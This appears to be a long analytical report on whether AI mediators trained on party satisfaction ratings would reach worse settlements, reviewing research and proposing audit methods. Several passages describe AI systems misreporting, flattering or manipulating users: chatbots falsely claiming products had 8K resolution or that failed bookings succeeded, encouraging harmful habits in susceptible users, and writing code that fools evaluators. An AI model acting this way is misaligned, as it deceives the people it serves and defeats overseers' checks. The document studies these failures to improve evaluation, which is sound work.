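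A positive correlation between ratings and results would not reveal the problem. Suppose every human mediator splits effort evenly, but some work harder than others. A mediator with 12 units of effort gets better ratings and better terms than one with 8, so a researcher who surveyed their clients would rightly report that satisfied parties tend to do well. The mediator that has 10 units and maximises its rating would score as well as one that splits 11.6 units evenly, but its outcomes would be only about half as good.

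The fixed budget is the weakest assumption in the example. A human mediator may have an hour, and sympathy uses some of it. A language model can write a kind sentence and consider the law in the same few seconds, and the AI mediator in the jersey dispute did more active listening and made more proposals than the human mediators. But there is a limit to how much a party will read, however fast the model writes. Effort spent on the terms can also lower the rating directly, even when there is plenty of time, because a claimant who hears that his case is weak may feel less heard. The example leaves this out, so it understates the problem in such disputes.

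### When customers find out what they bought

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) produced something very like the two ends of that table by training real chatbots to advise customers in an online shop. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution but could not see the products' features, so he had to ask the chatbot. One version learned from ratings customers gave straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings they gave after finding out whether their purchase met the requirement. A language model played the customers during training, and 200 people later tried the finished chatbots.

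| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the result |
|---|---|---|
| People's rating straight away (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Their rating once they knew the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A purchase that failed to meet the requirement counted as −1, buying nothing as 0, and the cheapest suitable item as 1. Nobody could have distinguished the two chatbots using the first row alone. During the simulated training, ratings of the first chatbot rose steadily while the value of what its customers bought fell below zero. In one case it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

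This is the clearest demonstration of strong decoupling so far, because training for higher ratings caused the worse results. The models were small and are now old, and the people who rated them were not the ones who had trained them. The remedy also depended on customers finding out the truth. Those who had bought nothing had no new information when they gave their second rating, much like a claimant who never hears what her case was worth.

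### Two experiments from 2024

Wen and colleagues had already shown that human approval can rise without any improvement in the work. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs, using ordinary reward signals not designed to encourage deception. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and they earned more when they judged correctly.

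Training raised people's approval of the models' answers by between 6 and 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. In one version of the reading task, people accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. The models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people usually try. A party deciding whether a settlement is sensible also has limited time and looks for familiar signs of competence, so a mediator trained on satisfaction surveys could learn to show those signs.

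In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, the chatbot's booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users gave poor ratings when told about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the user should travel.

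In another scenario, users talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist. Even when only 2% of them would reward it for encouraging a harmful habit, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background and encourage the habit, while giving everyone else proper advice. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy. Adding safety examples to the training did little. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but in some cases the chatbot then learned subtler manipulation.

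Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users to be pleased by harmful replies, and call one of their own scenarios unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what a model can learn from people's ratings, not how often real people would rate harmful replies highly. The 2% result is the more worrying one for mediation. A small-claims service handles disputes involving both experienced companies and people who have never been to court. A mediator could treat most parties well while giving empty reassurance to those least able to recognise it as empty, and average results would hardly change.

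### An update that users liked

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, went wrong in a similar way. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the launch. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

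OpenAI described this as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. Still, the episode shows that a company can weaken a safeguard, without removing it, by adding a signal that works against it.

OpenAI also failed to catch the problem before launch. It had tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions. It had relied partly on users' approval both to train the model and to check it. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. A mediation company that both trains and tests its mediator on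 end-of-session surveys would be likely to miss the same problem, and would probably have fewer expert testers to point it out.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Evidence about personal conflicts is more relevant to mediation than evidence about televisions. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 language models with people who had given advice on the same problems. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than the people did. In a set of online forum disputes where readers had agreed that the user was in the wrong, the models sided with the user 51% of the time.

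The researchers then had 800 people recall a real conflict of their own and discuss it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The flattering version was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was told to treat them as the opposite, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). On a seven-point scale, users of the flattering version were about one point more convinced that they had been right and half a point less willing to apologise or put things right. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A reward model trained on those ratings would learn to give higher scores to answers that take the user's side.

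Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with one that told people they had behaved badly, which exaggerates people's taste for flattery. They didn't test a neutral version, and they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. A good mediator would seldom condemn anyone, so the study doesn't show that parties would prefer flattery to careful questions.

In another of the experiments, participants read advice about an imagined conflict, and flattery had more effect on those who thought the adviser was objective. They became surer that they were right and even less willing to make amends. A mediator's authority depends on seeming objective, so the same flattery might do more damage coming from a mediator than from a friend. The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and raising that point of view is the most essential part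 of a mediator's job.

Ratings from ordinary users show a similar preference. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated, looking for ones in which the model might be distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users gave those conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. In a typical example from the wider study, Claude called someone's partner "toxic" or "manipulative" after hearing only one side.

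The pattern changed when there were signs of actual harm. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the model's advice or moral judgements and often regretted it, but remained above average when users had come to believe something false, since people can only penalise harm they notice. The figures don't show that the distortion itself caused the higher ratings, because users chose which conversations to rate and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply.

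### How much do ratings contribute?

Recent work suggests that training for approval doesn't explain all of this. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models at each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from ordinary text and example answers, they already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have afterwards. Preference training increased it in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

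*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of people's choices between chatbot answers. People chose the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and often because the user was right. But the collections differed sharply when a user had made an unjustified claim about morals or relationships. In those cases, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, but trailed by 2.3 points in a collection designed to capture diverse values across five countries.

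These findings fit the formula of Shapira and colleagues, in which training increases sycophancy only if agreeable replies are over-represented among the high-scoring ones. That depends on who is rating and what they are rating. Yang and colleagues studied general-purpose models, so their results are weak evidence about training on the satisfaction of people in the middle of a quarrel, whose opinions are probably closer to those 23.4 points than to the average. But they imply that a company can't get a candid mediator just by leaving surveys out of its training, because the model it starts from will already tend to agree.

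Replacing the parties' ratings with a language model's judgement wouldn't necessarily help either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had one model write marking criteria for values such as empathy and social harmony, then used the criteria to train another. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Models trained on criteria of this kind agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite criteria. The difference is small, even though the researchers had picked values that were likely to cause trouble, and values picked at random had effects in both directions. Still, someone describing a good mediator would naturally list empathy and harmony.

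### When both sides fill in the survey

Nearly all of this evidence concerns one person talking to a chatbot, but a mediator has to please two people who disagree. If it tells a tenant in front of her landlord that he has behaved disgracefully, it gains a good rating from her and loses one from him. Training on the average of the two ratings should therefore discourage the mediator from openly taking sides, and training on the lower of the two should discourage it more. The flattery that Cheng and colleagues studied would be hard to direct at both sides in the same room.

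An AI mediator could easily side with both parties in private. Mediators often hold caucuses, and an AI mediator can hold one with each party at the same time, throughout the session. One test that Yang and colleagues used takes conflicts from an online forum and retells each from the other person's side, to see whether a model clears both people of blame. A mediator that cleared both parties in separate private conversations might get two excellent ratings, and neither party would see what it had told the other.

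As in the jersey dispute, though, the mediator would probably need a settlement to get good ratings, and a party who has just been told he is entirely right may refuse to compromise. Training would therefore probably favour praise that doesn't lead either party to demand more. The mediator might tell a claimant that he was right to be angry and that $200 is a sensible settlement. He would be happier to hear this than to hear about the law, and he would settle for less.

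The parties' opposing interests also give no protection when a fact is unwelcome to both, as treble damages might have been in the health club case. Each side would probably have rated the mediator higher for saying nothing, unless the claimant had used the fact to negotiate a much better settlement and given that real weight in his rating.

Two of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results suggest that a mediator might also favour one side without anyone intending it. Across 14 models, inappropriate agreement averaged 34% with users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% with those who seemed open to it. A mediator that behaved the same way would correct the reasonable party more often than the stubborn one. Giving the models a short profile of the user raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, though the effect ranged from almost nothing to 21 points. A mediator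 might therefore favour a company that appears in fifty disputes a year, because it would have a detailed profile of the company but no profile of the customers.

### Whether real listening is cheaper than pretending

Training on surveys may well produce better listening, not just the appearance of it. Parties soon notice when a mediator gets the facts wrong or offers everyone the same sympathy. The most reliable way to seem attentive may be to follow what they say, and a language model has to process every message anyway. A mediator that understands what each party wants is also better able to find a trade.

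Suppose, in the ten-unit example, that half of all effort spent on listening also counts as effort on the terms. A mediator that maximises ratings would then spend all 10 units on listening, because listening now contributes to both. Outcome quality would be 18% lower than with an even split, instead of 45% lower. If all of the listening counted towards the terms, there would be no loss. How much a survey-trained mediator neglects its settlements therefore depends a good deal on how far a good settlement comes from understanding the parties rather than from things they don't know to mention.

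In a quarrel between roommates, the parties know what they care about, and the mediator can probably do most of the job by finding that out. In the health club case, a mediator could have listened perfectly to the claimant and still not learned about the New York statute. Training on surveys is likely to be safest in disputes where the parties already have the important information, and riskiest where one of them lacks it.

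A mediator could also understand a party's concerns, summarise them perfectly, and then make the proposal it would have made anyway, which would still be performed listening. The frustration effect is a partial check on this, because a reward model could learn from the low ratings of people who felt ignored. But people who realised they had been ignored only after filling in the survey would not give those low ratings, so a mediator could avoid the penalty just as well by delaying that realisation as by listening.

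The parties' right to refuse is a firmer check. Unlike the students whose goals an experimenter imposed, they can walk away from bad terms, and a mediator whose sessions often fail will get poor ratings if those parties answer the survey. If they leave without answering, the data will omit those failures. The right to refuse also doesn't protect people from bad terms they fail to recognise.

These arguments suggest that a mediator trained on surveys would listen well, settle most of its cases and stay quiet about whatever neither party wants to hear. It would be unlikely to resort to crude flattery. Many parties would be better off with it than with no mediator or a careless one. The losses would fall mainly on people who didn't know what they were entitled to, and other evidence would probably reveal those losses before their ratings did.

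### The experiment nobody has published

No published study appears to have trained a mediator on the parties' satisfaction and measured what happened to their settlements. The Habermas Machine was trained on people's approval, but not in disputes that ended in settlements. Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot on satisfaction and measured the results, but each customer dealt only with the chatbot, with no other party involved.

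Hale and Gratch gave their human mediators a bonus that depended on an agreement, so the study did not test an incentive to make anyone feel heard. Chen and colleagues recorded the satisfaction of simulated parties, which a developer could easily turn into a training signal. Their instructions defined a highly satisfied party as one that had stated its position clearly and received a positive response from the other party and the mediator. A mediator trained on that definition could score well by being encouraging, whatever the terms of the settlement.

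A direct experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could take two copies of the same model, train one on parties' ratings, and randomly assign both to new disputes where the researchers know each side's priorities and legal position. If the trained copy received higher ratings but produced settlements with worse terms, that would be strong decoupling. If both improved, the ratings were a reasonable training signal for those disputes. Some of the disputes would have to involve a party who doesn't know an important fact, since otherwise the training could easily look harmless.

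## How to measure a mediator so that good ratings require good outcomes

Any such experiment needs a way to score settlements that doesn't depend on how much the parties liked them. Researchers have several ways to do this, and a court or company could use most of them to check a mediator that is already handling disputes. Each misses something, so an evaluator has to combine them.

### Role-plays with known priorities

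Terms are easiest to score in a simulated dispute like the one over the jersey, where both sides' priorities are known before it starts. An evaluator can calculate the joint gain and each side's share of it. Compromises can earn partial credit. In Hale and Gratch's trial, a seller who put 40 points on refusing a refund and then gave a partial one got 20 points for that issue. Sellers could earn up to $3 extra by winning what they had said they wanted, which gave them a reason to state their priorities honestly.

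Researchers also need to know how much there was to gain, because no mediator can find a trade between people who care about the same things in the same proportions. Hale and Gratch measured this as one minus the cosine similarity of the two sets of priorities:

potential = 1 − (b · s) ÷ (|b| × |s|)

Here b and s are the lists of points that the buyer and seller gave to the issues. The result is 0 if the lists are proportional and 1 if the two sides care about entirely different issues. If the seller had the average priorities in that study, the result would be only about .08, because she and the buyer both cared most about the refund. If she put 10 points on the refund, 60 on getting the buyer's review removed and 15 on each of the other issues, the result would be .54. In a test made up of disputes like the first one, a skilled mediator would look little better than a clumsy one.

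Role-plays are good at exposing a mediator who calms people down but misses obvious trades. They are worse at exposing one who keeps quiet about a legal right, because the instructions usually tell each participant everything that matters. Researchers can fix this by leaving a fact out of one party's instructions, such as a statute that triples her damages, and checking whether she learns it before she signs. They can also test how well the mediator listened by hiding both sides' priorities from it and asking it to estimate them at the end.

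The choice of human mediators for comparison matters too. In *AI and Mediation*, an evidence review presented in March, McLaughlin (2026) concluded that every comparison of AI with people had used untrained volunteers or law students, and so made AI look better than it should. Bergen and Kraus did use professionals, but only to prepare students for a negotiation that never happened.

### Experts who haven't seen the settlement

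In a real dispute, an evaluator can ask several lawyers or judges to read the case documents without seeing the settlement. Each estimates the claimant's chance of winning, the likely award, and the cost of getting it. The evaluator then checks whether the settlement falls within the range of their estimates. This is the most direct way to find people who gave up a lot without knowing it.

The health club case shows how much depends on the experts' opinions. Treble damages would have been $936. If the experts gave the claimant a one in three chance of proving fraud, his claim was worth about $312 before costs, and a settlement worth perhaps $425 was a good one. If they gave him a two in three chance, his claim was worth about $624, and he did badly. The case documents might not show which estimate was right, since that depended on what the club's staff had told him and whether a judge would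 believe his account.

Such errors matter less when evaluators average over many cases. Experts who are too generous to claimants will make the same error for every mediator, so they can still tell which mediator gets better terms if courts assign cases at random, which courts seldom do. Wissler (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Court-Connected Dispute Resolution in Civil Cases*, reviewed ten studies of small claims mediation and found only one that had essentially randomised cases between mediation and trial. Two of the studies found that claimants got a smaller share of their claims in mediation than from a judge, and two found no difference.

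A company might want to replace the experts with a language model, which could assess thousands of cases cheaply. McLaughlin cites a 2025 study in which AI tools built for legal research gave false information in 17–33% of their answers. Newer models may do better, but a company should first check the model against experts on a sample of cases. It should also use different models as mediator and judge, since a model that has no information about a statute will neither mention it when mediating nor flag the omission when judging.

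### Who paid, and who came back to court

A few months after a settlement, a programme can contact both parties, or search court records, to find out whether the defendant paid and whether anyone returned to court. Wissler found eight small claims studies that checked compliance, typically one to six months after mediation. In those studies, the parties fully kept between 62% and 90% of agreements.

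Satisfaction ratings can't replace checking what happened afterwards. Resolution Systems Institute's *Small Claims* reports that, in Vidmar's Ontario study, satisfaction with the outcome was unrelated to whether defendants complied.

High compliance isn't always due to the mediator. In Maine, defendants paid in full in 70.6% of cases that settled in mediation, 52.8% of cases that went to trial after mediation failed, and 33.8% of cases that only went to trial. The defendants whose mediation failed had not agreed to the result, so something other than consent must have made them more likely to pay than those who only went to trial. Perhaps mediation made them more willing to pay, or perhaps people who are willing to mediate are more willing to pay in the first place.

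Defendants are also more likely to pay when they owe less, as happened in the Boston courts. A mediator could therefore improve its compliance rate by persuading claimants to accept less. Suppose one mediator's claimants settle for $300 and collect all of it, while another's settle for $600 and collect an average of $450. The first mediator has perfect compliance, but the second's claimants receive $150 more on average. A better measure would compare the money claimants receive with the experts' estimate of what the claim was worth.

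### A second rating, after a look at other settlements

The shoppers in the study by Liang and colleagues rated two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. A party to a settlement may never find out how good it was, so a programme would have to tell her. It could ask her to rate the session as usual, show her several anonymous results from similar cases, and then ask her to rate it again.

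Suppose two mediators both average 4.5 at first, but when their clients rate them again after seeing what others got, one falls to 4.4 and the other to 3.2. The second mediator's first ratings probably depended on clients not having that information. Van den Bos and colleagues' experiments on missing information give good reason to expect such differences. Some people would change their answers just because they were asked twice, so the programme should randomly pick half of the parties to answer again without seeing any comparisons.

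The survey should also have separate questions about the money and the mediator. Someone who learns that others got more will naturally be less pleased with her $200. If she also trusts the mediator less, she may suspect that it kept something from her.

Comparing a settlement with similar cases can mislead if the cases are poorly chosen. If a mediator persuades every customer to accept too little, each customer's settlement will look fair next to the others. The comparisons should therefore include court awards and other mediators' settlements. Even then, no two disputes match exactly, so whoever picks the cases can make almost any settlement look good or bad.

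It is also uncomfortable to show people that they did badly when it is too late to do anything about it. A programme with good comparisons should probably show them before anyone signs. It would lose one way to measure how uninformed the mediator's clients are, but the clients would be better informed. No court seems to have tried showing the comparisons, either before or after signing.

### Changing what one party said

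None of these measures shows whether a mediator's listening had any effect on what it proposed. With an AI mediator, an evaluator can test this directly, because the same conversation can run again with one statement changed:

1. Stop a recorded dispute just before the mediator makes a proposal, and have it write 50 proposals.
2. Change one thing that a party said. For example, the claimant now says that she needs the money by the end of the month to pay her rent.
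3. Have the mediator write 50 more proposals.
4. Compare the terms in the two sets, ignoring the sympathetic language.

The repetition is necessary because a language model can give different answers to identical messages. Suppose 10 of the first 50 proposals include payment by the end of the month. After the change, 48 proposals mention the claimant's rent, but only 11 include payment by then. This is performed listening, because the mediator acknowledged her problem almost every time but hardly changed its proposals. If 38 had included early payment, her words would clearly have made a difference.

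Evaluators should also change details that ought to make no difference, such as a party's name or dialect, and check whether the mediator's proposals change. Sullivan, Shack and Henry, in *Pressing Questions for the Use of AI in ADR*, describe a chatbot that suggested a salary of $79,375 for a lawyer called Tamika and $82,485 for one called Todd. A mediator might similarly propose different sums to different people, and neither party would be able to tell.

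A changed proposal isn't necessarily a better one. If the claimant says she is desperate and the mediator lowers the sum, it has listened closely and used what she said against her. Sometimes a proposal should stay the same, for instance because the defendant has no money until next month. Evaluators therefore have to decide in advance which changes should matter and in which direction, and a panel of mediators could help.

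The test also works only on statements somebody made. The health club claimant never mentioned treble damages, so there was no statement about them to change. An evaluator could instead plant a clue by having him say that the club had advertised equipment it didn't own, and see whether the mediator asks about it or explains that the law may treat this as misrepresentation.

A human mediator can't hear the same session afresh, so the nearest equivalent is to give many mediators different versions of a written dispute. Nobody seems to have published this kind of test on human or AI mediators, although it would cost a developer very little.

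### Scoring a design for listening

Another approach is to examine how a process is set up instead of what it produces. *Scaling Up Good Listening* (Grancea and Ţuţui, 2025) proposes a Listening Incentives Score for systems that use AI to let very large numbers of citizens deliberate. The score has 36 yes-or-no items worth one point each, covering every combination of three kinds of listener, three levels of listening and four kinds of support.

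The listeners are the citizens, whoever summarises their contributions, and the politicians who will decide. Receptive listening, the lowest level, means taking in what someone said. Responsive listening means answering it with questions or reasons. Apophatic listening, a term from the political theorist Andrew Dobson, means setting aside one's own categories and being open to revising one's ideas. The four supports are a channel for communication, a facilitator, training in listening, and rewards or penalties. An evaluator asks, for example, whether the design gives citizens a channel for responding to one another.

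Grancea and Ţuţui scored two designs. In mass online deliberation, citizens post written proposals and an AI system groups similar ones. In rotating mini-publics, citizens talk in small groups that keep changing, and AI summarises what each group said.

| Listener (maximum 12 points each) | Mass online deliberation | Rotating mini-publics |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 2 | 6 |
| Whoever summarises | 2 | 1 |
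| Politicians | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 7 |

The mini-publics scored higher overall because citizens could discuss the issue directly with one another, with a facilitator's help. But the online design did better on the part most like a mediator's job. Citizens could object to how the AI had grouped their proposals, and the AI would change the grouping if reviewers thought the objection was justified. Citizens in the mini-publics had no similar way to challenge the summaries. Someone who cared mainly about whether speaking could change the result might reasonably prefer the online design, despite its lower total. Neither design encouraged politicians to respond, so both risked letting citizens speak without influencing decisions.

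The score rates incentives in the design, and Grancea and Ţuţui say it doesn't measure how well anyone listens. A mediation service could earn points for letting parties comment on a draft settlement and then make only token changes. The score is most useful before a service exists, for checking whether the design gives people a way to correct the mediator. Once the service exists, changing what people say and checking whether the proposals change is more informative.

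### Two mediators, one pass mark

An evaluator who has both ratings and outcomes must decide how to combine them. In this invented example, two mediators handle the same set of role-plays. The parties rate each mediator from 1 to 5, and the evaluator converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Mediator A | Mediator B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Rating on the 0–100 scale | 90 | 80 |
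| Joint gain, as a percentage of the most possible | 70 | 85 |
| Average with equal weights | 80 | 82.5 |

B wins on a simple average, but A wins if ratings count for more than 60% of the total, and there is no obvious way to choose the right weight. The developer of A could also overtake B without changing the settlements, since raising A's rating to 4.9 would bring its average to 83.75. Under any weighted average, a higher rating can make up for some lost value in the settlements.

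A pass mark removes that option. Suppose a mediator must achieve at least 80% of the possible joint gain before anyone looks at its ratings. Mediator A, at 70%, fails even if every party gives it five out of five, so its developer has to improve the settlements first.

The mediator with ten units of effort got its highest rating by putting 1.5 of them into the terms. If a pass mark required it to put in at least 4, its rating would fall by 4%, while outcome quality would rise by about 60%.

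A mediator could reach 80% on joint gain by giving nearly everything to one side, so a pass should also depend on how the gain is divided, for example by requiring that neither party does worse than she would have by walking away. Averages can also hide bad results for the people most at risk. B's 85% might be 90% in nine disputes out of ten and 40% in the tenth. A mediator trained on surveys is most likely to harm people who lack some important fact, so it should have to pass separately on disputes that include such a person.

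Pass marks also have drawbacks. If the pass mark is 80%, a mediator that scores 81% gains nothing by improving to 95%, so the mark should rise as mediators get better. Chance can also decide whether a mediator near the mark passes. If joint gain varies between disputes with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the evaluator needs about 140 role-plays to be confident that B, which averages 85%, is really above 80%.

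### Why programmes fall back on surveys

Many courts already know that satisfaction is an incomplete measure, but surveys are what they can afford. Resolution Systems Institute says it developed its survey toolkit because courts often lacked the resources to get good information about their programmes. Its *Model Surveys*, produced with the American Bar Association, include forms for parties, lawyers and mediators, with notes on every question.

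Surveys also seem to give answers sooner. Hale and Gratch's impasse rates were 58.0% with human mediators and 47.3% with AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, a researcher needs this many disputes in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The two rates are p₁ and p₂, and 7.85 comes from the chosen significance threshold and chance of detection. The formula gives about 340 disputes per group, nearly seven times the 50 that had human mediators. For ratings, the formula is n = 7.85 × 2 ÷ d², where d is the difference measured in standard deviations. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes 63 people per group, or 64 after a small correction. A court that mediates 20 disputes a month and gets one survey from each could finish the ratings study in under seven months, but the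 impasse study would take almost three years.

The comparison is a little unfair to outcomes. A fall in impasse from 58% to 47% is only about 0.2 standard deviations, and an equally small difference in ratings would also take about 340 people per group to detect. Surveys detect a difference sooner when ratings change more than outcomes do, as one would expect with a mediator that has learned to please, so detecting a difference quickly is not evidence that it is important. Joint gain is a score, like a rating, rather than a yes-or-no result, so a role-play that measures it could also detect a difference of half a standard deviation with about 64 disputes per group.

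Compliance takes even longer to measure. Detecting a rise in full payment from 70% to 80% requires about 290 agreements per group. If half of all disputes settle, each group needs about 580 disputes, and it then takes several months to see who pays.

Satisfaction can also be high when fewer than half of cases settle. According to Resolution Systems Institute's summary of a programme in San Mateo, California, 48% of the small claims mediation cases surveyed had settled, yet 91% of respondents called mediation a positive experience. Only 208 of the 600 people surveyed across the court's dispute programmes replied, and satisfied participants may have been more likely to do so. People can benefit from a session that doesn't end in agreement, so these results don't show that the programme was bad, but neither the settlement rate nor the satisfaction rate measures how good the terms were.

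### What current guidance asks for

The most detailed guidance on evaluation is the *ODR Evaluation Performance Measure Framework* (2021) from the National Center for State Courts, an American organisation that advises courts. It covers online dispute resolution and sorts measures into four groups: users' outcomes and satisfaction, access and equity, efficiency, and sustainability. The aim is to "guard against overreliance on one type of indicator". Courts are also supposed to compare online cases with ordinary ones on every measure.

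The four groups do not, however, measure who got what. "Outcomes" in the first group means whether a case ended in a decision on the merits, a settlement, a dismissal or a default, so a court could fill in the whole scorecard and still not know whether tenants were signing bad agreements. The framework treats the favourability of outcomes as an additional measure because the right way to assess it varies with the type of case. It describes this measure as particularly important where one side tends to be more powerful, as in debt and eviction cases. One suggested method is to compare the first demand with the final sum.

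Guidance on AI concentrates on how people use it. In 2026, the National Center for Technology and Dispute Resolution and an international council on online disputes issued advice for mediators, judges and others. According to UMass Amherst (2026), the advice calls for human oversight and disclosure, and includes a checklist on matters such as access, fairness, legal compliance and data protection. A mediator could meet most of these sensible requirements and still settle cases badly. The Family Mediation Council's *Guidance on the use of AI in Family Mediation* (2026) sets out principles for British mediators and says that advice on individual tools would be impractical because there are so many and they change so quickly.

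Two proposals come closer to testing results. Law360 Canada's *Recommendations for ethical, effective AI use in family law online dispute resolution* call for regular audits to check for differences in outcomes by race, gender and social class. McLaughlin lists independent accuracy tests, with results published on something like a food label, as one option for regulators. A label for mediators could report joint gain, the result for uninformed parties and the share of money actually paid, next to the satisfaction score that companies already advertise.

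### Objections

People disagree about what a good settlement is, so any pass mark favours somebody's view. Sullivan and colleagues ask whether an AI mediator should concentrate on reaching settlement or on the parties' relationship, and how much emotion it should encourage. They note that a skilled human mediator adjusts both from case to case. Evaluators who disagree about the ideal settlement can still agree that some settlements are bad. Few people would defend an agreement that a claimant signed because nobody told her about a statute that tripled her damages. Evaluators can set the pass mark to exclude cases like that and publish the other scores separately for people to weigh as they like.

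Sullivan and colleagues also worry that numbers will replace interviews. Their concern is reasonable, because only an interview showed that the "very satisfied" jewellery seller in Albuquerque was unhappy with her settlement. Interviews with a small sample would help explain low scores and might reveal problems that nobody had thought to measure.

Confidentiality makes mediation harder to evaluate. Parties speak freely partly because the session is private, but most of what an evaluator wants to know is in the transcript or the agreement. McLaughlin describes MAIA, a tool the Singapore International Mediation Centre uses to prepare cases, which deletes its data after five minutes of inactivity. That protects the parties, but a mediator that did the same in live sessions would leave nothing for an auditor to read. Role-plays and changed transcripts avoid the problem if volunteers write the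 disputes. For real cases, a service could ask permission to keep only the type of claim, the sums and whether anyone paid. Even this might identify people in a small town, and those who refuse permission may differ from those who give it.

Results also arrive slowly, and a company may have replaced its model before the first defendants have finished paying. The practical answer is to run quick tests with role-plays and changed transcripts before each release, then use expert reviews and payment records to check whether those tests predict real outcomes. If mediators that do well in role-plays get poor settlements in court, the role-plays need changing.

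I think the most serious objection is that any outcome measure can become a target too. A mediator that records the parties' priorities and is then scored against them could persuade a claimant to say that she cares less about money, so someone else should record her priorities before the mediator speaks to her. Hale and Gratch's scenario comes from a public collection of dialogues, so a developer could train a mediator to do well in that one dispute. Evaluators therefore need scenarios that developers haven't seen. Using several measures also helps, because a tactic that raises one score can lower another. Talking claimants down improves compliance but looks bad to the experts, who would prefer a large promised sum even though compliance suffers if nobody pays it. A mediator might still find a way to do well on every measure without helping anyone, but that would be much harder than getting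 good satisfaction ratings by sounding kind.

### What satisfaction is still good for

Only the participants can report some facts about a session. On a California Courts survey form, participants report whether the mediator "appropriately encouraged settlement" or "applied too much pressure to settle", and whether the parties had a chance to talk about what was important to them. An expert could not determine either from reading the final agreement. Being treated with respect also matters in itself, so there should be a pass mark for treatment too, and a mediator that gets excellent terms by bullying people should fail.

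Low ratings deserve more attention than high ones, because a party who says she felt pressured gives the programme a reason to read the file, while a satisfied party may have done well or may not know what she missed. The programme should keep questions about treatment separate from questions about the result, and survey the parties again once any settlement money is due. CADRE, an American centre for special education disputes, includes sample exit and follow-up surveys in its evaluation guide. The follow-up could ask whether the party has learned anything since the session that she wishes the mediator had told her.
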